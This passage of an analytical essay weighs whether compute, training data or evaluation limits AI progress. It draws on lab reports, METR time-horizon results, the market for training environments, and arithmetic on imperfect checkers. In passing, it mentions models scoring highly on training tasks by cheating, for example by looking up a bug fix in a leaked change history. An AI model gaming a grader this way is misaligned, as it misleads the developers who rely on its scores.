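But an input can be the binding constraint while taking only a small share of spending, if money cannot buy more of it quickly. Suppose a laboratory spends $99 million on chips and $1 million on the only ten expert reviewers it can hire, and that a 1% increase in either raises output by 0.5%. Another $1 million spent on chips would raise output by about 0.5%. Ten more reviewers, if they existed, would cost the same and raise output by 41%, so reviewers are the binding constraint despite taking only 1% of the budget.

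Chips may also be hard to buy quickly, in which case their share of spending understates their importance. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its revenue growth of early 2026, because there was not enough compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute. For now, they can still grow by outbidding other users, but once they use most of the compute, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

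Past growth can be misleading for the same reason. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the extra chips that more productive researchers would need. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the laboratory also quadruples its R&D compute, progress is four times as fast, but without the extra compute it would be only 2.1 times as fast. Splitting the 80% in proportion to the exponents attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

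This assumes that Anthropic could keep buying chips at about the same price. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In that case, compute would explain less of the past acceleration because it was hard to get. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", but METR expected no significant shortage of experimental compute there over the next twelve months.

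### Kaplan's figures from Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave better evidence on training compute in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations.

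A training run of this size costs little compared with Anthropic's budget. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what the company spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. It must use most of its chips for other things, such as serving customers, running experiments or powering its own agents.

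Kaplan also compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). The differences in score must come largely from what happened after pretraining, when graders supply the training signal.

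This only partly supports the evaluation claim. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and reasoning models such as o3 use more of it on each answer. Laboratories also need compute for experiments that test which training methods work, so Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures weaken the argument about training compute but strengthen the one about experimental compute, because laboratories run experiments to find better algorithms.

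### Experiments as evaluation

People who think evaluation is scarce can reply that most experimental compute is used for evaluation. Those who stress compute describe experimental compute similarly. Tadepalli writes that R&D compute "runs the tests of these ideas". In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the reason given for expecting a compute bottleneck is that ideas eventually need "compute-intensive, experimental verification". An interview with an Anthropic researcher in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits chips to a big training run.

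Suppose a researcher trains two small models that differ only in how their training data is ordered, to test whether a new ordering helps. The runs serve only to judge the idea, so they are as much a part of evaluation as the benchmark that scores the models. By this reasoning, up to 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to evaluation, though some of that compute will have gone to exploratory runs that suggested ideas rather than tested them.

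Whitfill and Wu's second estimate then supports both sides. They calculate the number of frontier experiments a company can run as

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x measures how well the company can predict the results of large runs from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are reliable guides, x is 1,000. Doubling x increases the number of experiments exactly as much as doubling research compute does, and a better way of predicting results is a better evaluator. If researchers and experiments really are complements, a laboratory with many AI researchers needs more tests, and it can get them from more chips or from more informative small runs.

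The reply succeeds, but if experimental chips are a means of evaluation, it makes no sense to say that experiments are limited by evaluation rather than compute. Spending on those chips is then no longer evidence for either side. It also follows that if a laboratory could get a free and accurate verdict on an idea before testing it, most experimental compute would become available for other work. The arguments about training and inference compute would remain, because a laboratory that knew exactly which ideas worked would still have to train and run the model.

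The remaining dispute over experiments is whether more chips can provide the judgement a laboratory needs. For a change to pretraining they usually can, since twice the chips will run twice as many comparisons, and both sides would recommend buying them. To find out whether a new model gives better medical advice, however, the laboratory needs doctors to read the advice or an automatic judge it can trust, and twice the chips will only produce twice as much advice to assess. One side would still recommend buying chips in this case, while the other would recommend hiring doctors.

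## The case that data is the binding constraint

People who think data is the binding constraint argue that a model cannot learn what its training data leaves out, however many chips it trains on and however carefully people grade its answers. If a laboratory hires doctors, for example, they would rather it ask the doctors to write good medical advice for the model to learn from than to grade the model's own advice.

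Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Five named data as a limit, compared with 11 who named compute. One scientist at a leading AI company thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". No constraint came up in nine of the 25 interviews, so researchers who didn't mention data did not necessarily reject it as a limit.

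### The stock of human text

The older form of the argument is that pretraining uses up text faster than people write it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimated that web pages indexed by search engines hold about 510 trillion tokens. It judged only 10–40% of this text good enough to train on, but estimated that repeating it could make it worth up to five times as much, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens become 400 trillion in a little under four years. The paper's median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

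Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would add 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop, because they thought developers would find other sources of data or ways to need less of it.

It is hard to tell how close developers are to the limit now. The paper uses a standard rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute:

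D = √(20C/6)

D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of operations. For the 9.4 × 10^26 operations estimated for GPT-6 Astra, the rule gives 56 trillion tokens, a seventh of the stock. However, developers often train a smaller model on more text, because it costs less to run afterwards. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that the leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter (adjustable weight) as the rule recommends. At that upper limit, the same compute would require ten times as much text, or 560 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock. Some of the compute probably went to reinforcement learning, though, which needs no new text.

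OpenAI's own figures show no sign that a shortage of data is slowing pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Even if that is right, a shortage of text did not prevent the catch-up. But the measurements cover only code, so they are weak evidence about subjects where good text is scarcer.

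Developers have also got more out of the text they have. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, and that new designs were often valuable because they made larger training runs possible.

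Part of the gain from data came from better filtering. Some recent datasets were filtered with a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Such a classifier is an evaluator, so some of this progress in data is also progress in evaluation.

### Training on a model's own output

Another way to get more text is to have models write it. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues warned that this could lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the last and quality declines, with rare content disappearing first. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a language, and each new model learns from 100 words written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the first sample will omit the word, and if it does, no later model will use it.

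The warning applies when developers throw away the original human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that if they keep it and add the synthetic text to it, the error levels off. Suppose, for example, that each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, then produces a new batch of the same size. If each batch replaces the last, the variance of the estimate after k generations is k times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch is only 1/k of the data and adds 1/k² as much variance as the first. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's variance, the limit that gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title.

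*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, because it finds that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero. But it compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of purely real data. Models trained on mixed data can do worse in that comparison without getting worse from one generation to the next, and a laboratory that has run out of human text has no additional real data to use instead.

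Filtering out bad synthetic data helps too, although the benefit can fade. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained in rounds on their own answers after a reward model removed the poor ones. Performance rose and then fell when every round used the same amount of synthetic data, but generally kept rising when each round used more than the last. Even then, some models declined after very long training.

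Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a general reason why a model needs something beyond its own output. Let Q be the distribution of the current model's outputs and R that of its successor. If the successor trains only to predict the current model's output, its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the current model's output is, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, so perfect training produces a copy of the current model. If training is imperfect, the successor will differ, but nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement.

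Zenil and colleagues also reject the idea that every generation needs some minimum share of outside data. In their model, each generation mixes a share of outside data with the previous model's output. If that share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. If it falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever.

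The argument is sound, but it proves only that imitation alone brings no improvement, and developers rarely rely on imitation alone. A model that judges answers better than it produces them can pick the best of its own attempts and learn from those, with no outside signal. Zenil and colleagues would count this selection as a new objective. They worry that a rising score in such a loop may only mean that the model has become more consistent with itself.

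The case for data is stronger for empirical facts. Computation can derive what a model's data already implies, such as a theorem that follows from known axioms. But it cannot add information about the world that the data lacks, like the side effects of an untested drug.

This supports the evaluation claim at least as much as the data claim, because the outside signal does not have to be data. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who won. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check.

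### The market for environments

The newer form of the argument is that laboratories now lack expert demonstrations and environments for reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from later training. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. This progress did not depend on more web text, but it did require practice tasks, most of which developers have to build from scratch.

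Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups about the market. The table combines the prices they gave with published estimates.

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, and occasionally $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
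| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, many of them startups with fewer than 20 employees. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. Laboratories also build their own environments, and data companies such as Surge and Mercor supply doctors, lawyers and other experts to write the tasks.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models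 improve, though Mercor's business depends on that being true.

Spending on environments is still small next to spending on compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

Nobody knows how many environments laboratories need. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the prices in the table, those tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Other kinds of work have far less coverage. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the public benchmarks it indexed cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs. If a laboratory bought 100 training tasks for each of those 18,797 job tasks, at $1,000 per training task, it would pay about $1.9 billion. This is a tenth of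 OpenAI's projected compute budget, so money alone probably does not explain the shortage.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said quality control was the bottleneck in producing this kind of data. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Someone has to make sure that contractors are not submitting chatbot text, that each task is possible, and that a model cannot get a high score by cheating. A bad task also wastes the compute a laboratory spends training on it. This bottleneck is therefore a shortage of evaluation.

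### Inside an environment

Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding problems, turns past bug fixes on GitHub into environments, each with a task, a setting and a grader.

- The task is a description of the bug.
- The setting is a copy of the software from before the fix, along with the tools to edit and run it.
- The grader is a set of tests. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

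The automated process started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. It kept a problem only if the original programmer's fix passed the grader and the programmer had also added or changed a test.

Developers who have good tests can make as many tasks as they like. In a related project called SWE-smith, a language model puts bugs into working software, and the developers keep the bugs that make at least one test fail. So a shortage of data here is really a shortage of evaluation.

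The setting in which the model works costs money separately from the tasks. If a laboratory buys a copy of Slack for $300,000 and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, half the money goes to the copy, which takes ordinary software engineering to build. A carelessly built setting can also undermine a good grader. For example, if the copy of the software includes its later change history, the model can look up the fix instead of working it out.

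### What a grader cannot supply

A model learns nothing from even a perfect grader if all its attempts fail, because training works by favouring better attempts over worse ones. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model gets right at least 2–3% of the time. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success if the model's success rate is 2%, but only a 0.6% chance if the rate is 0.01%. When a model's success rate is too low, training it on demonstrations can raise the rate enough for it to learn from its own attempts.

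Suppose a repair takes ten steps, with ten options at each, and the grader checks only whether the machine works at the end. There are 10 billion combinations, but a technician could show the right one in a single demonstration. A grader that marked every step separately would remove most of the demonstration's advantage, because ten attempts would be enough. But someone would have to know the right steps to write that grader. The laboratory therefore has to get the technician's knowledge whether it uses a demonstration or a detailed grader.

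The data claim remains distinct from the evaluation claim where the information a model needs is missing from its training data. Much of what skilled people know is not written down, and some events, such as unusual surgical complications, are so rare that few people have seen them. More graders would not help a model whose training data contains no such case, but a record of one might.

Sometimes nobody yet has the knowledge a model needs. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will have to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. The investor Zhan, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, argues that human-built environments inherit human limitations, and prefers companies such as Periodic Labs, which tests AI-designed materials by experiment. When a laboratory makes a new material to test a model's prediction, measuring the material both grades the prediction and produces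 new data.

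## The case that hard-to-check work lags but is not blocked

Models are getting better at legal work, financial analysis and philosophy, although no program can grade these reliably. Benjamin Todd (2026) argues from this in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that a shortage of good checks delays AI but doesn't stop it. Todd thinks AI is "just a couple of years behind" on such work and would probably become superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks if existing trends continued for four more years. Todd also thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but are probably still improving fast.

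### Todd's four premises

Todd distinguishes being bad at something from improving slowly at it. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months in both coding and law, but the legal tasks are only 1/32 as long. Law is then five doublings, or 20 months, behind coding, and it stays 20 months behind. If the length doubled only every eight months in law, models would need 40 months to reach coding's present level, and by then they could handle coding tasks about a thousand times longer than they can now. Law lags in both cases, but it would be blocked only if the legal tasks that models can handle stopped getting longer.

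The next premise is that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. A laboratory may need an hour of a lawyer's time to grade an attempt instead of a second of computing time, but it can use the grade in the same way. This is convincing when checks are merely expensive. However, *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* points out that "hard to verify" covers many different problems. A commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. Money helps less when experts disagree about what a good answer is, or when nobody ever finds out whether the answer was right.

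Todd also thinks skill carries over from easy-to-check tasks to hard-to-check ones. A model that has learned to prove theorems may have learned to notice unsupported steps, which is useful in legal memos too.

The last premise is that researchers might quickly discover learning algorithms that need far less feedback. Todd thinks the search for them is probably itself a checkable task, so it could succeed in as little as a year. For example, a researcher could hide most of the answer key to a set of mathematics problems, use the remaining answers to train one model with the old algorithm and another with the new one, and then use the hidden answers to check which model learned more.

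If Todd's first premise is true and models are improving quickly at hard-to-check work, that is enough to show that such work merely lags, for as long as the trend lasts. The second and third premises are reasons to expect the trend to last, and the fourth is a reason to think progress could be even faster.

### How training reaches work that no program can grade

Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's guide, reduces the problem to where the reward comes from when nobody can easily check the answer. Developers have three main sources.

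A rubric breaks one hard judgement into several easier ones. For a legal memo, an expert might give four points for finding the controlling case, three for the correct filing deadline, two for answering the other side's best argument and one for staying under two pages. A memo that does everything except answer the other side scores 8 out of 10, and training makes the model more likely to write memos like it than memos that score 5. A person or, more often, another model decides whether the memo meets each criterion. The rubric doesn't cover whether the client should sue at all unless its writer included that question.

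Human preferences are useful when people can recognise better work but can't list what makes it better. Raters see two answers and pick one, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores two points more, the prediction is 88%. The laboratory can use the reward model to score millions of new answers that no rater will see. The model's scores reflect what raters like, which may not be what is true or useful.

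Real-world outcomes, such as a court accepting an argument, a patient recovering or a fund making money, may arrive after the laboratory has replaced the model. The laboratory can avoid the wait by using old cases. For example, it might give a model the papers from a lawsuit that ended last year and reward it for predicting the ruling. This works well for predictions but less well for new strategies, because the old case doesn't show how the court would have ruled on a different brief.

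### Three benchmarks of judgement

Todd's main evidence that these methods work, or at least that something does, comes from benchmarks in areas people think of as unverifiable.

| Benchmark | What the model does | How it is scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates over 1,000 arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety | By comparison with experts' ratings | Steady gains for three years; on trend to match experts in the first half of 2028 |
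| TastEval | Designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to fine-tune a model for a task | By the performance it gets for the compute it uses | Gains sped up around the start of 2026 |
| Harvey LAB | Carries out realistic legal tasks as an agent | By the share of tasks completed | None for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, about 16% for GPT-6.2 in November |

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) comes from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. It is probably the best of the three for Todd's purpose, because philosophy has no answer key. But the model only has to judge arguments, and thinking of a good one may be harder. Models are also scored against experts' judgments, so a model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. LMCA could therefore show that AI has caught up with experts in 2028, but not that it is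 superhuman at philosophy. Todd reports similar gains on another Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments.

TastEval is less relevant to the dispute over hard-to-check work. A researcher with good taste needs fewer experiments to reach a result, so the benchmark measures taste by how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. This works because a program can measure the performance. The benchmark doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, which is the part of research taste that takes years to judge.

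The Harvey result is striking because the tasks resemble paid work, though 84% of them remain undone. The March figure comes from a results page labeled version 1 and the November figure from a page without that label, so the tasks or the grading may have changed in between. The rise also does not show that skill carried over from coding to law, since laboratories have been paying lawyers to write training tasks.

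Todd also cites market evidence. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January, but four months later he said agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. By these figures, the average AI-heavy book earns a little under half as much as the average other book, which fits a lag fairly well. But sales depend on price and marketing as well as quality, and firms may buy legal AI mainly for work that is easy to check.

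### METR's update of November 2026

METR has less of a stake in the argument and has tested both kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's time-horizon measurements. METR needed longer tasks because most of those behind its original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The new suite adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement.

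The length of tasks that AI models can finish kept growing exponentially for tasks with a checkable result. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the 40-hour horizon. METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change would move the 3.6-month doubling time to about 3.2 or 4.0 months. If the human times are systematically wrong, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either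 direction, so a 40-hour horizon might be 17 hours or 92. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would not affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task difficulty would. That could happen if METR found more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it.

The results on judgement were worse. METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But it also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

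These statements are compatible if METR's bar is lower than its standard for an evaluation it would run. Faisal reads them this way, commenting that "promising is not the same as usable". On this reading, models visibly improved in a year while the number of useful designs stayed at zero. Todd would expect this, although two ratings a year apart can't show how fast models are improving or whether they will continue to improve.

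Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result is probably not independent of Todd's evidence, since METR (2026) had already used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before release in September. Todd and the press agree about the facts, but Todd emphasises how fast models are improving and the press emphasises the remaining gap.

METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

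### Is the gap staying the same size?

Todd's "couple of years" requires AI to improve at hard-to-check work about as fast as at other work. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* provides some support for this. METR scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources and the difficulty of telling when one has succeeded. Messiness hurt AI's performance more than people's, but AI improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. However, these were all software tasks that METR could grade.

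OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on the real work its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

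If time horizons for both kinds of work double every 3.6 months, gaps of 33 and 41 times amount to 18 and 19 months, which is consistent with Todd's "couple of years". But the gap may be growing. Naam also compared real-world performance with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, and found that the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100. That discrepancy had roughly tripled since June. If that is right, real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecast assumed. This may be partly because employees hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving quickly.

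Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason for doubt. Three of its measures show that progress sped up, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has automatic graders. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up. If those tasks kept improving at the old rate, they fell further behind programming and mathematics.

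Hard-to-check work can fall further behind without being blocked. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research with two kinds of taste. The first is picking small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, which researchers can check by running the large version. The second is picking measures that track what people want from an AI model, which is much harder to check. In its forecast, the first kind improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second by half a standard deviation. At these rates, AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds improve at the faster rate.

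A sixfold difference in the rate of improvement therefore causes a delay of only 20 months. The delay is short because, in the model, AI speeds up research, so a calendar year soon contains several years of progress at the 2025 pace. But ronbodkin assumes that the hard-to-check kind of taste improves at all, so the model can be used to estimate the delay from slow improvement but not to determine whether improvement would stop.

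### The tasks missing from the data

Todd writes that it is hard to find any kind of task on which AI isn't improving rapidly. But his search, like the count of self-improvement loops, can include only tasks that somebody has managed to score. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares this limitation to "searching under the streetlight".

Even where a grader exists, it may miss much of what people care about. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the patches by recent AI agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. This weakens Todd's argument only if maintainers accept a smaller fraction of passing patches as scores rise. If they always accept half, and the pass rate rises from 20% to 80%, then the share of acceptable patches rises from 10% to 40%, so both grow fourfold.

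Benchmarks with human graders partly answer the objection, because they don't need an automatic check. LMCA, the comments on research notes and METR's evaluation-design task all use human graders. So does Text Arena, where people compare models' creative writing side by side and the best models have improved steadily. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to passages by novelists such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. But a person can read a passage in a minute and an evaluation design in perhaps an hour, while a research programme or a company's strategy takes years to judge. No benchmark has yet graded AI on a meaningful number of such programmes or strategies. Readers' preference for a single passage is also weak evidence that AI can write a good novel.

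The missing data could hide progress as well as a lack of it. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, asked 12 OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 to reproduce a 2018 experiment. In the experiment, two players, one of them lying, argue over which digit an image shows and take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

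Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most succeeded, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the difficult parts, o1 built a real version of the game in one of three attempts, and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. One mistake from that generation of models was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate. Checking only whether the experiment worked would have hidden this progress for years.

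The researcher also thinks the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because every attempt was so bad that a grader could not have told better ones from worse. Work can seem uncheckable because models are not yet good enough at it. This is a useful warning, but it rests on a single task with a known answer. The researcher could write the list of 14 requirements because other people had already done the experiment, and nobody knows the requirements in advance for a new research question.

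### Does skill carry over?

If skill carries over well from checkable tasks to hard-to-check ones, laboratories need fewer graders for the hard-to-check ones. The evidence is mixed. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. But its skill did not carry over fully to a more open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

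An analyst with access to METR's task data and transcripts tried to find out what makes a task easy for AI, and found almost nothing. The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and rate the task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent can check its exact score, whether the work resembles common training data and whether known approaches are enough. The analyst then compared these ratings with how far four models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded the success rate implied by each task's length. If the length implies 50% and the models succeed 70% of the time, they have exceeded it by 20 percentage points.

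The three features the analyst had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the other features, only whether known approaches were sufficient had a statistically significant effect, and that was barely significant, on one of three measures. Being able to check one's own score did not clearly help.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that checkability explains everything. All the tasks were software tasks that a program could grade, so even the least checkable was far more checkable than philosophy. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find that height hardly matters, because nearly all of them are tall. A model also assigned the scores for each feature, and some were debatable. The analyst still believes that AI is much stronger at some tasks than others, and guesses that the main reasons are similarity to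 the training data and the chance to improve a solution in small steps.

If gains depend on similarity to the training data, some apparent carry-over is the result of direct training, and gains in law come more from tasks written by lawyers than from progress in mathematics. A laboratory could settle much of this by training one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, training another on legal tasks as well, and having lawyers grade the work of both without knowing which copy produced it. If the first copy made most of the same gains, Todd's third premise would be well supported.

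### Finding better ways to learn

Todd's fourth premise offers a way out if carry-over turns out to be weak, since a model that learns from very little feedback can manage with a few expert judgements. People learn this way all the time, so such algorithms are presumably possible. But the search for them could be long even if the results are easy to check. Training speed is easy to measure, yet the agents in METR's NanoGPT test soon ran out of improvements. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that it cannot, so people cannot yet simply leave the search to AI.

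The new algorithm would also need data to learn from. ronbodkin quotes Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will appear only as people use AI throughout the economy. An algorithm that needs one example where today's algorithms need a thousand would make much better use of an expert's time, but it would still need that one example. If nobody has tried selling a product in a new market, there are no sales to learn from.

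## How much an imperfect checker costs

Most evaluators make some mistakes, so how far hard-to-check work lags depends partly on what those mistakes cost. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and a checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Of all the model's attempts, a share pt are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

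pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a model gets a hard problem right in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, then in 100,000 attempts the checker accepts 950 right answers and 990 wrong ones. Only 49% of the accepted answers are right. The table keeps t, the share of right answers accepted, at 95% and varies the model's success rate and the share of wrong answers accepted.

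| Model's accuracy (p) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

Ten times as many attempts would give ten times as many accepted answers, but 51% of them would still be wrong. A better model would raise the share that are correct. Raising the model's accuracy from 1% to 50% helps as much as making the checker a hundred times less likely to accept a wrong answer. Compute can therefore make up for a poor checker if it is used to train a better model, but not if it is used to make more attempts with the same one.

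The first checker in the table is very useful to a reviewer, even though 51% of the answers it accepts are wrong. It reduces the number of answers the reviewer would read to find a right one from about 100 to about two.

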